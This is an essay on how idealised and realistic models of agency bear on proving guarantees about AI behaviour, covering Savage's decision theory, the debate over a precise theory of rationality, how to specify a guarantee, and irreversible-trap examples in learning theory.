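# Idealised and realistic models of agency, and what can be proved about AI behaviour with each

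## Crisp models, wide models and what a guarantee says

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a language model that reads a customer's emails and books flights. People mostly learn what such a system will do by testing it, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. For some uses, such as flying an aircraft or moving money between accounts, engineers would like a mathematical proof that the system will never do a particular thing. A proof needs definitions, so the engineer first has to write down a model of the agent and its surroundings, and anything she proves is about that model. The models that yield theorems most readily come from economics, statistics and theoretical computer science. They tend to describe agents nobody could build, with unlimited time to think or a complete catalogue of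 the ways the world might be. Whether anyone can learn about a real system from a theorem about such an agent depends on the details.

### Agents, policies and expected utility

The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions with new observations and, in many models, with rewards, which are numerical scores for how well things are going. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed so far to its next action. Two programs that follow the same policy count as the same agent in such a model, even if they work quite differently inside. This vocabulary also sharply separates the agent from the environment, which is awkward for an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it reasons about.

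The standard account of how an agent should choose is expected utility theory. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, built it from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves nothing relevant out. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. Savage laid down seven postulates about consistent preference and showed that anyone who obeys them chooses as if she had a probability P for every event and a utility U, a number for how good it is, for every consequence. With finitely many states, the expected utility of an act a is

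EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a(s)),

where s runs over the states. An *expected-utility maximiser* picks an act for which this sum is as large as possible.

### A small theorem and a missing action

Savage's example is an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. Suppose an agent can only (A) break the sixth egg into the bowl or (B) throw it away. Savage described the consequences in words and gave no numbers, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

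| Action | Egg good (probability 0.9) | Egg rotten (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: break into bowl | 10 (six-egg omelette) | 0 (no omelette) | 9.0 |
| B: throw away | 7 (five-egg omelette, good egg wasted) | 8 (five-egg omelette) | 7.1 |

A maximiser with this table never picks B. If the egg is good with probability p, A is worth 10p and B is worth 7p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − p, so A is worth more whenever p is above 8/11, about 0.73. The theorem therefore holds even if we don't know the exact probability, as long as rotten eggs are reasonably rare.

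A *specification* is the exact statement of the property that the behaviour should have, which here might be "the egg never goes in the bin". A *guarantee* is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the behaviour has this property", sometimes with a probability attached. In the omelette case, the assumptions include the utilities, the range for p, and the claims that the agent maximises expected utility and has only two actions. The proof takes these assumptions as given, so it is not evidence that they are true.

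Now put a saucer on the counter. The agent can break the egg into the saucer, look at it, and then either tip it into the bowl or throw it out. Allow half a unit for washing up, and this action is worth 9.5 if the egg is good and 7.5 if it is rotten, which comes to 9.3 on average. That beats 9.0, so the maximiser uses the saucer, and one egg in ten goes in the bin. Nothing has happened to the theorem. It is still true of every maximiser with those two actions and those utilities, and there is no longer any such maximiser in the kitchen. (Throwing the egg away *unopened* does still lose to the bowl, so a pedant could save one reading of "never picks B". Whoever asked for the guarantee was presumably worried about the bin.)

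The saucer also undermines guarantees about *regret*, which is how much less an agent earns than the best policy would have earned in the same environment. In the two-action model, an agent that always uses the bowl has zero expected regret because no available policy does better. Once the saucer is an option, the same behaviour has an expected regret of 0.3 per egg, or 30 units over a hundred eggs, so a proof of low regret holds only relative to the policies included in the comparison.

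Savage knew that his table was incomplete. He wrote that "break into bowl" should really be several acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster. He dealt with missing states in the same way. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, the two states become four. This works once someone has noticed what is missing, but the economist Ken Binmore doubts that working with axioms helps anyone to notice. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) wrote that the usual format of definition, axiom, proof and theorem "closes the mind to factors that are not written into the formalism". He compares this with Euclid's geometry. Greek geometers who measured triangles in a field would have found that the angles add up to very nearly 180 degrees, but the angles of a triangle that covers a good part of the Earth's surface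 add up to a lot more. Euclid's proof is correct, but it assumes a flat surface.

### Crisp and wide

The two-action omelette is a *crisp model*, meaning that it has a few exactly defined parts from which theorems follow. A *wide model* is meant to cover real agents, with their limits, inconsistencies and surroundings, and is usually stated less exactly. These labels are informal, and there is no theory of crispness. Other writers speak of clean and messy models, precise and imprecise ones, or normative and descriptive ones. The last pair doesn't quite match, because the same crisp postulates can be used either way. Savage thought his own made a "crude and shallow" prediction of what people do, and he wanted them mainly for policing his own decisions. People disagree about whether a theory of real agency could ever be precise.

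A wide model has to cope with choices like one the philosopher Sara Aronowitz describes in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*. A diner slightly prefers the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles. Then she notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than the Xi'an noodles and doesn't intend to order, and she starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles. Psychologists have documented this kind of reversal many times. An expected-utility maximiser with fixed utilities can't do it, because adding a third dish doesn't change the utilities of the first two. So if the cook with the omelette is a person, the theorem can also fail for her because having the saucer as an option changes how she ranks the bowl against the bin.

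Aronowitz compares two explanations. In a model by Howes and colleagues, the diner has perfectly orderly preferences but can only consult them through noisy samples. The Lanzhou noodles give her evidence about the Xi'an noodles, which are probably quite good if they are clearly better than another dish. In an account by Icard, which Aronowitz adapts to the same mathematics, the diner's preferences are her dispositions to sample one way or another, with no orderly list behind them. No experiment on her choices could distinguish the two accounts. This matters for guarantees because a theorem about what the diner will order holds under both accounts or neither, while a theorem about what she *wants* may hold under only one. The example also shows that a wide model can be precise, since the sampling model is mathematically exact and still a good deal closer to a person than the omelette table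 is.

### What idealisation is for

Philosophers of science have spent decades studying how false models can work. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, calls idealisation the "intentional introduction of distortion" and finds little agreement in the literature about what justifies it. Two of his three kinds matter most for models of agents (the third is the use of several incompatible models of the same thing).

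*Galilean idealisation* is a simplification that makes a problem tractable and can be removed later. For example, a hockey puck that starts sliding at 10 metres per second on a frictionless surface keeps that speed for ever. A physicist can put friction back by adding one term, which makes the speed after t seconds 10 − μgt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ measures how rough the surface is. On very smooth ice, with μ at 0.01, the puck loses only about 1% of its speed in the first second, so the frictionless model is excellent over that period. But the puck stops after about 100 seconds, and the frictionless theorem "it never stops" is false on any real surface, however smooth.

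The prediction "about 10 metres per second, one second from now" still holds if the assumptions are slightly wrong, but "never stops" failed because any error in the assumptions makes it false. The guarantees people want about AI systems are very often claims that something will never happen.

*Minimalist idealisation* keeps only the factors that matter most, with no plan to restore the rest. A teacher who wants to explain why a moving body needs no push to keep it moving leaves out friction because it would hide the point. Biologists do something similar when they explain a trait by natural selection alone and leave out migration and random drift. The usual defence, given in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, is that the omitted factors are irrelevant and restoring them would hardly change the predictions. A proof about an agent can rest on the same defence, provided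 that somebody has checked that the omitted factors are irrelevant, since a factor can look minor and still matter.

Critics doubt that anyone can fully reverse an idealisation, since no scientist has ever had a complete picture to return to. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, accept this but argue that full reversal was never necessary. Their main case is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which the electron obeys Newton's mechanics although it moves at a sizeable fraction of the speed of light. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, which gave more accurate energy levels. His model matched Bohr's when the electron was slow, so physicists could see how much error the false assumption had caused and where. Sommerfeld's model still treated the proton as a featureless point, and nobody then knew what was inside it. On this view, scientists justify an idealised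 model one step at a time, by comparing it with a somewhat less idealised one, and only within some range of conditions.

This seems right, and it suits guarantees well. The condition "p above 8/11" is such a range. But it was easy to find because p was already a number in the model that could be varied, whereas the missing saucer was not. Applying a model's result to its target can take work even when everyone knows how the two differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of engineers who tow a 1:100 model ship through water. They can't just multiply its resistance by 100 to get the real ship's resistance.

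Theorists of rational agents often defend idealisation by analogy with physics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes their argument that, just as physicists begin without friction and add it later, a theory of rationality may begin with an agent that has unlimited memory and computation, and then judge real agents by how close they come to it. An ideal agent, for instance, never holds inconsistent beliefs, while a real agent can't even check whether its beliefs are consistent. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2 to the power 140 combinations of true and false, and the encyclopedia estimates that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them.

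One objection to the argument is that an agent with no limits may not be conceivable as an agent, since it would never need to work anything out. That isn't very damaging, because frictionless planes are impossible too and physicists still learn from them. A more serious objection is that physicists go back and add the friction, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a standard to aim at, but someone who wants to know what a particular machine will do also needs to know the size of the error, which nobody has worked out.

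### Savage's small worlds

Savage saw the difficulty in his own theory. Strictly applied, it requires a person to make only one decision in her whole life, choosing a policy for living it after considering every possible policy in every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. People instead simplify the full situation into a smaller decision problem and apply the theory to that. Savage called the simplified problem a *small world* and the full situation the *grand world*.

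A small world, in Savage's sense, is one that neglects some distinctions between states. Its states need not be few enough to list in full, and his postulates require infinitely many. If a dozen eggs include one brown one, and the cook cares only about that one, her small world has two states, "rotten" and "good", each of which lumps together 2,048 states of the whole dozen. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* distinguishes small worlds from large ones by whether it is always feasible to consider the possible consequences before acting, or whether some can't be considered until they arise. A board game is a small world almost by definition. Scientific research isn't one because, as Binmore says, nobody could have expected Newton to allow for speeds that don't simply add up near the speed of light.

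Consequences get lumped together as well, and here Savage found something unpleasant. "Winning a convertible" sounds like a definite prize, but what it is worth depends on things the small world leaves out, or on the very event at stake. Suppose that Jones thinks a hot summer and a cool one equally likely, and that a convertible is worth 9 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is hot is worth 4.5 to him, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is cool is worth 0.5. An observer who treats the car as a prize of fixed value can only explain the nine-to-one ratio by concluding that Jones thinks a hot summer 90% likely. Savage's general formula for the probability that such an observer will infer is

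Q(B) = E(h − g | B) × P(B) / E(h − g),

where P(B) is the person's real probability for the event B, and h and g are the better and the worse prize. Q equals P when the advantage of h over g is, on average, the same whether or not B happens. That is plausible for numbers drawn from a drum and quite wrong for convertibles and summers.

Jones is perfectly consistent throughout. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all seven of his postulates and still have the wrong probabilities. He called a small world that satisfies the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*, and one whose probabilities also match the grand world's a *microcosm*. He thought the risk of being fooled in practice was remote, but he admitted that he had no usable test for it and called this "ground for caution". Someone who infers from Jones's choices about cars that he gives a hot summer a 90% probability can prove that he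 will pay nearly 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the summer is hot, when in fact he will pay about 50.

Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice comes down to judgement and experience. The designer of a program that reads email and spends money needs such a rule, though the designer of a chess program hardly does. The first designer also faces two questions that Savage left open. One is why proofs about agents seem to need idealisations when the agents that people want proofs about are real. The other is whether a wide model, which keeps the limits and inconsistencies, can support any proof.

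## Deciding whether agency admits a precise theory

A researcher who wants to prove things about AI agents first has to decide whether to look for an exact general theory of agency, like the one we have for motion. If such a theory exists, a few years of searching could yield theorems about systems nobody has built yet. Otherwise, she will have spent those years on agents that can't exist, when she could have studied one particular kind of machine. Since 2018, people who work on AI safety have debated whether such a theory exists, mostly in essays and comment threads, under the name *realism about rationality*.

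### Momentum and fitness

Realism about rationality is the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. A sceptic of the view named it by analogy with moral realism. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram trolley rolling at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram trolley and sticks to it, the pair rolls on at 2 metres per second, whether the trolleys are steel or wood. An animal's fitness is roughly how many descendants it can expect to leave. Biologists can't work that out from a beetle's legs and colouring, because it depends on the whole animal and its environment, including which birds live nearby.

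Sceptics of a precise theory of agency expect intelligence to be like evolutionary fitness, which nobody has a formula for. Human brains and neural networks are both messy, and their ability to cope with unfamiliar problems need not come from a simple principle, since animals also thrive in habitats they didn't evolve in.

The two sides differ most over extrapolation. Everyone describes other people as having beliefs and goals, and this works well enough in everyday life. Realists think that extending the description to a much smarter agent is like using Newton's laws, which are very accurate and fail only at the extremes. Sceptics think it is more like a caveman reasoning about outer space from what happens when he throws a rock.

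The comparison is less tidy than it looks, because biologists do prove things about fitness. Take the Price equation. In its simplest form, where offspring grow up exactly like their parents, it is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two go together. Suppose (pretending that voles reproduce alone) that two voles weigh 30 grams and raise one pup each, while two others weigh 40 grams and raise three each. The covariance is 5 and w̄ is 2, so the average weight should rise by 2.5 grams, and it does, from 35 to 37.5. The equation is exact for any population of this kind. But it gives no hint of *why* heavy voles raise more pups, and somebody has to go out and count them.

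A concept can be part of an exact mathematical theory even if its value in a real case has to be measured. A theory of agency with such concepts would still support guarantees.

Sceptics of a precise theory of agency now make a narrower claim, which the vole example does not refute. They accept that fitness is a sound concept but deny that perfect fitness is. An organism that lived for ever and had infinitely many young would not be the ideal beetle, they argue, and nobody would have discovered evolution by studying it. Perfect rationality may likewise have no definite meaning when taken to its limit, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to start from an ideal agent and work down to real ones.

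Defenders of theory answer that a general theory can be much simpler than any of its instances. Geologists can hope for a fairly simple account of which coastlines are possible and which are likely, even though no one expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa. On this view, brains and neural networks are like individual coastlines. Computer science already has a similar theory, complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they require. Knowing a problem's class can save a programmer from looking for a program that can't exist, though it doesn't give her the best one.

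One reason to doubt that agency admits a precise theory is that methods tend to get more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, which for n = 1,000 is roughly a quarter as many if constant factors are ignored, and methods that take about n^2.4 are more complicated again. If good thinking is like this, it will be very hard to prove anything about the best agents. A defender of precise theory can accept all of this and still have a simple theory of how many steps such methods take. I find this defence convincing as far as it goes, but an engineer who must vouch for one machine needs to know the details of how that machine works.

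Some people who work on the theory say they do it for other reasons. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, quotes Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that long championed this research: "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". Demski works on agency because it still confuses him, and because he thinks AI safety work is fairly hopeless while people remain so confused. Biology offers some support for this approach, since Darwin's theory helped biologists greatly even though he had no formula for fitness. But it helped them understand animals in general, and has never let anyone guarantee what a particular animal will do.

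### How far up a theory reaches

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the sceptical argument that matters most for proofs. He starts by observing that people build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python gets the sum without having to think about how the machine stores the numbers. In the older language C she does have to, because a sum can be too big for the space that holds it. Programmers call an abstraction *leaky* when its users have to think about the details beneath it. A search engine is built on many layers that hardly leak, with logic gates near the bottom, and nobody could explain how it works by talking only about gates.

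Shah thinks theories differ in the same way. Doctors can infer from the theory of natural selection that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but that is only one short step from the theory, and the theory doesn't support many further levels of reasoning built on top of it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, use this distinction to define a *precise theory* as one that can support two or more further levels, and an *imprecise theory* as one that can support one at most. They suggest that economics would be precise to the extent that economists can reason from one person's preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.

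Shah argues that theories of agency will always be imprecise, and that real AI systems lie at least two levels above them. The theory would first have to change how people do machine learning, which would then have to produce the AI. Rice calls them levels of *indirection*, since machine learning isn't exactly built out of the theory. Each step adds assumptions. If a safety argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. Shah made this argument with weak confidence.

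The definition is somewhat circular. If "precise" just means "able to support two levels", then imprecise theories can't do so by definition. The useful question is what allows a theory to support anything, which the replies to Shah address.

One reply is that a theory can be wrong and still be relied on if it comes with error bars. Transistors occasionally fail, but computers work anyway because engineers plan for it. If a component gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, an engineer can wire up three and take the majority answer, which is wrong only when at least two fail, or about 0.03% of the time. To work this out, she needs to know the failure rate and that the failures are independent. If every failure comes from a power surge that hits all three components, the majority answer is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single component.

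Shah doubts that a theory of agency will have error bars narrow enough to be useful. He points to deep learning, where theoretical bounds on how well a network will do on new data were mostly too loose to explain the field's main successes. The real disagreement seems to be about how wide the error bars would be, and nobody has figures for that.

A commenter on Rice's survey, *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, argues that every abstraction loses something, and that precise theories are better because people can work out how much they lose. Economists know that real shoppers aren't perfectly rational, but they keep the assumption because they can begin to estimate how inaccurate it is. A more lifelike account of shoppers' quirks can leave them unable to calculate what a whole market will do. The false model is more useful here for the same reason that Bohr's model of the atom was useful once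 Sommerfeld had a correction to compare it with.

Demski's side also draws on computer security, where engineers look for an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than trying to predict attackers in detail. Shah answers that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that people can't work out how to state them from an imprecise theory of agency. This is a strong answer, because the omelette theorem had few assumptions and the one that failed was about which actions the cook really had.

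### Designing an agent and being handed one

Rice's survey is most useful for a distinction he takes from Demski, though he isn't sure he means quite what Demski meant. Let P(x) stand for "we understand agent x well enough to predict how it will act". One ambition for a theory is

∃x P(x): there is some agent that we understand.

A much larger one is

∀x P(x): we understand every agent, whatever it is.

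For the first, researchers need to design a single capable agent whose workings they can follow, using whatever methods make that easiest. For the second, they need a theory that covers any agent, including a neural network whose internals nobody can interpret, and roughly predicts its behaviour.

A programmer can write a sorting program and prove that it sorts, but no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do, so programmers can't expect to verify every program they are given. Similarly, a full account of how birds fly is long and messy, and engineers built aircraft that fly faster than birds without having one.

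Much of the disagreement over realism goes away once we see that the two sides often have different agents in mind. The sceptics' examples are brains and trained networks, which the theorist must take as given, while the defenders are often thinking of an agent that someone will design. Agency in general could be as messy as fitness while some artificial agent is as orderly as a sorting program, in which case both sides would be right. Demski expects that people will one day build agents from the ground up, and he also thinks that predictions of what agents do will have to stay approximate.

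Rice also sets out what each side must show. In its strongest form, the case for putting this research first requires that work on making machine learning safe directly is unpromising, and that at least one of the following holds:

- an imprecise theory is enough to help;
- a precise theory exists, and it helps;
- a theory that predicts arbitrary agents exists.

A proof that no precise theory exists therefore removes only the last two. A critic must still show that imprecise theories are useless, which is why Shah's argument about levels matters so much. Rice and Manheim argue more modestly that the research has some value for safety, whether or not it deserves priority. This claim avoids most of the dispute and is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to choose this work over any other.

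An understandable agent could be possible in principle but of no practical use if nobody wants to build it. Paul Christiano thinks there are "reasons to expect the details of reasoning well to be 'messy'", according to a summary of his views by the researcher Jessica Taylor, which Rice quotes. If he is right, an agent tidy enough to understand may reason worse than a messy one that a computer finds by trial and error, in which case companies will use the messy one. Daniel Dewey raised a related worry that the exact descriptions in MIRI's research might be too demanding to apply to any practical system.

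Whether a researcher can expect a precise theory depends largely on who picks the agent's design. If she does, she needs only one agent that she understands, so a precise theory is a reasonable bet. If a company hands her a finished network, she can't rely on the claim that some agent admits a precise theory, but she doesn't need the claim that every agent does. She needs to understand that network, or the part of its behaviour that matters, and may be able to do so with methods that would fail on most others.

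She may also have to accept something less than a proof about the real system. One of the replies to Rice describes three grades of assurance. The strongest is a mathematical definition of safe behaviour and a proof that a practical algorithm meets it. The second is a proof about an *impractical* algorithm, with informal reasons to think that a practical one behaves similarly. The weakest is a rigorous account of how things can fail, with informal arguments that a given algorithm avoids those failures.

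The middle grade calls for caution, as Q-learning and deep Q-learning show. In Q-learning, a program keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation and corrects the table as it goes. Under suitable conditions, the table provably converges to the right values. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, because the table would be far too big for most interesting problems, and the commenter knew of no such proof for it. Its resemblance to Q-learning is a good reason to try it, but doesn't make the Q-learning proof apply to it.

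### Whether theorists need experiments

Researchers who bet on theory also have to decide how to look for it. Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations*, online by August 2025, takes its title from the usual name for this kind of research. He describes spending his time reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems. He can't think of an experiment that would help, because powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to make for the purpose, and he thinks existing models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and are trying to work out what follows from them.

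Altair compares the study of agents to computer science. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer, and Altair doubts that Turing ran into any problem that an experiment would have solved. Since computation doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, theorists could do the mathematics once they had the right definition. Altair admits that the study of agents hasn't reached that point, and that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

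A long comment under Altair's essay raises several objections to this. People remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be an unusually lucky case, since many intuitive ideas have never had a neat formal definition. A theory of agency can also be tested on humans, who are intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and on current AI models, which are easy to question. If a theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter asks, why expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI?

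Another reader answered with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's ideas about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic replied that scientists came to trust such ideas only after checking them against observation.

Both have a point, because they are talking about different stages of the work. Euclid could prove his theorem about triangles without measuring anything, but checking whether it held for real fields would have required measurements. Similarly, Altair doesn't need experiments while he looks for definitions, but anyone who uses his theorems to vouch for a machine does. His claim that existing models don't show the relevant behaviour is the part of his case most likely to become outdated, since it depends on what the latest models do.

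### Agents with limits

Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, doubts that there is a clean theory to find. In *We are confused about agency*, he puts the probability that his title, a slogan his colleagues often repeat, is simply wrong at about 65%. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists already share powerful concepts for describing agents. He thinks expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but that there is no equally neat theory of *bounded* agents, which have limited time and memory, and he doesn't expect anyone to find one.

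He compares agency to life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution by natural selection, and are all limited by thermodynamics. But they use an enormous variety of mechanisms, and no single theory covers them all. Agency may be similar, with one good model for how agents learn and another for how they bargain.

A commenter objected that when a theory has flaws, there is usually a better theory that contains it as a special case. Physicists call this a *correspondence principle*. In relativity, for instance, a body's momentum is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 10 metres per second, that differs from Newton's mv by less than one part in a quadrillion. The commenter argued that a full theory of agents with a resource bound b should likewise turn into the theory of unbounded agents as b grows without limit.

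Wyeth accepted the principle but denied that it helped, because it shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like *if* there is one and gives no reason to think there is. The commenter agreed that he hadn't proved such a theory exists and said he was only explaining where his expectations came from. Wyeth is right about the logic, but neither of them has much evidence on whether the theory exists. Physics may be a poor guide, since its theories are unusually tidy.

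Even if a theory of bounded agents smoothly approaches the ideal theory as the bounds are relaxed, a guarantee such as "the agent never does this" might hold only for the ideal agent. Similarly, a frictionless hockey puck that never stops is exactly the right limit for pucks on smoother and smoother ice, but every real puck eventually stops.

### Doing without an ideal

Some critics think it is a mistake to treat real agents as imperfect versions of ideal ones. They deny that agency is a *natural kind*, a category whose boundary comes from the world rather than from our interests. Gold is the standard example, because an atom either has 79 protons or it doesn't.

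Agents are harder to sort. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one participant asked another which of about twenty things were agents. The second counted a nematode worm, a dog and Amazon the company. He considered a thermostat a very weak agent or perhaps none, and said that calling the United Kingdom an agent was "sometimes useful and sometimes not". He thought of agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, and saw no need for a sharp definition in AI safety. That works in conversation, but anyone writing a proof about "all agents" has to choose a definition that either includes the thermostat or excludes it.

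The usual argument that real agents will drift towards the ideal involves a *money pump*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. According to the argument, agents that don't behave like utility maximisers lose out in this way, so capable agents will come to behave like utility maximisers. But this implicitly assumes that the agent has a preference, or is exactly indifferent, between any two options, as Savage's first postulate requires.

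Suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, but can't rank either against being a good lawyer. If she swaps whenever she has no objection, she might move from good writing to law and then to bad writing, and end up worse off. She can avoid this by swapping only for something she definitely prefers, provided her definite preferences are *transitive*, meaning that she prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C. Any series of swaps is then an improvement overall, so she never ends up with something she ranks below what she started with.

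The theorem uses no utility function. The money pump was supposed to establish that she has a single ranking of all her options, and she still doesn't have one. Her behaviour could be described as maximising something, but so could nearly any behaviour. So a theorem can be precise without being about an ideal agent. This one is modest, though, because it allows her to spend her life as a bad writer, if she began as one, and turn down law every time.

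The philosopher Elijah Millgram goes furthest, arguing in *Bounded Agency* (2019) that philosophers should stop trying to describe the ideal agent. He thinks agents are distinguished by staying on course. A ball kicked across a car park towards a car may blow off its path, while a person walking to the car will allow for the wind and step around children in the way. Millgram calls this quality determination and argues that whatever supports it in one setting can undermine it in another. Good health helps the hero of an adventure film stay on course, but in a war with mass conscription, sickly people can keep to their plans because they are not conscripted.

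Millgram applies this to different designs for an agent. One driven by fixed goals doesn't know what to do when its goals stop making sense, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the nobility. One that runs on plans does well where life is orderly and badly in a failed state. One that does more of whatever feels good can find new goals when the old ones lapse, but it can become an addict. An ideal agent would have to keep functioning in every environment, so it would have to keep changing its own design. Millgram argues that we can't make sense of such an agent, because an agent's stake in what it does depends on its design. If it no longer has the goals that made it care, it isn't clear what would keep it acting. He recommends studying agents one type at a time, as the early botanists studied plants.

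His argument counts against an agent that is ideal in *every* environment, but not against the maximiser in the omelette table, whose environment has two states and whose options are all listed. A researcher who takes his advice can still prove theorems, but each will be about one design in a stated range of environments, and different designs will need different assumptions. For an agent that does more of whatever feels good, one assumption would have to be that it can't reach anything that acts directly on the feeling.

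## Writing out the claim: what a proof has to assume

After choosing a design, an engineer still has to write down exactly what she wants to prove about it. Suppose a company lets a program read its email and pay its invoices, and the finance director wants a proof that the program will never pay out more than $1,000 in a day. Nobody could prove this claim as it stands, because it leaves too much unspecified.

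### The blanks in a guarantee

Written in full, a guarantee about an agent usually has this form:

for every policy π in A and every environment μ in E, P(the history is in G) ≥ 1 − δ.

The set A contains agents, each described by its policy, and the set E contains environments. The *history* is the record of everything the agent did and observed, in order, and G is the set of histories that count as good. The number δ is the largest chance of failure the finance director will accept. The engineer has to specify all four before she can start a proof.

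If A contains every possible program, the claim is false, since some programs will pay any invoice that arrives. She could let A contain only the current version, but then the proof doesn't cover the version the company installs next month. If the program keeps learning while in use, she also has to decide whether A includes what it becomes after a year.

E needs as much care. Suppose the program keeps to its limit by adding up the payments the bank has confirmed today. If the bank takes an hour to confirm, the program can send 900 dollars at noon and another 900 at half past twelve, because its total is still zero. The claim may be true if the bank confirms each payment before the program can make another, but it is false if the bank is slower.

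To define G, she has to decide what counts as a day. Payments of 900 dollars at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. stay within a 1,000-dollar limit per calendar day but exceed the same limit per 24 hours. G can also be impossible to satisfy. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, calls a set of good histories *viable* if an agent that has behaved well so far always has a good action available, whatever happens next. The 1,000-dollar limit is viable because the program can always pay nothing. But if the director also requires the program to pay every invoice on the day it arrives, two 600-dollar invoices in one morning leave it with no good action.

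The probability needs a unit, since a 1% chance of failure per payment is very different from a 1% chance over the program's whole life. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) draws a related distinction between making the average chance of catastrophe go to zero and making the total chance do so. Suppose the chance of disaster at step t is 0.1/t, independently of what happened before. Over a million steps, the average chance per step is only about 1.4 in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 76%, and it approaches 100% as the number of steps grows.

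The order of the words matters too. Even if every lock has a key that opens it, it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock. Similarly, each environment in E may have a policy that is good in it, even if no single policy is good in all of them.

### Choices that can't be undone

An agent is in one of two worlds but doesn't know which. In the first, action L earns 1 point at every step forever and action R earns 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent's first choice is final. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn 1 point per step.

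Let p be the probability that the agent's policy picks L at the first step. The agent hasn't observed anything yet, so p is the same in both worlds. On average, it earns p per step in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 0.5, and no policy can guarantee an average of more than 0.5 per step. A coin toss guarantees exactly that average, although any particular agent that uses one earns either 1 per step or nothing.

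Over T steps, the agent's expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second, so in one of them it is at least T/2. Theorists call a class of environments *learnable* if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T in every environment in the class, so its regret per step shrinks towards zero. This pair of worlds isn't learnable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which calls the two outcomes heaven and hell, credits the example to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter.

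The argument doesn't depend on how clever the agent is. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent with unlimited computing power, does no better, because more computation can't reveal which world it is in. So a more idealised agent won't restore the guarantee, and the engineer has to change something else. The example shows only that nobody can prove a useful regret bound that covers all environments. Real agents may still avoid traps, since the real world often provides clues, such as labels on bottles.

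Most theorists respond by restricting E. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes that an agent can recover from any error. Either the environment resets after each attempt, as in chess, or the agent can get from any state to any other. The assumption fails when a single action can be catastrophic, which is where people most want guarantees.

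Other theorists change what counts as success. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes results that measure an agent's performance only from the state it has ended up in. By that standard, an agent in hell performs perfectly, because every action there earns 0.

The engineer can also give the agent more information. If she assumes that the first world has probability 0.9, an agent that picks L earns 0.9 per step on average, but this guarantee depends on that figure being accurate. Alternatively, the agent can ask an advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for agents that can hand a decision to an advisor, provided that the true environment is one of a finite number, each with finitely many states. In the two worlds above, if asking takes one step and the advisor knows the answer, the agent loses 1 point in total. The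 engineer now has to assume that the advisor can recognise traps, rather than that there are none. *Learning When Not to Learn* uses no advisor and instead lets the agent hold back when it is unsure. Its main regret bound assumes that the agent's inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution.

### Predictors too powerful to vouch for

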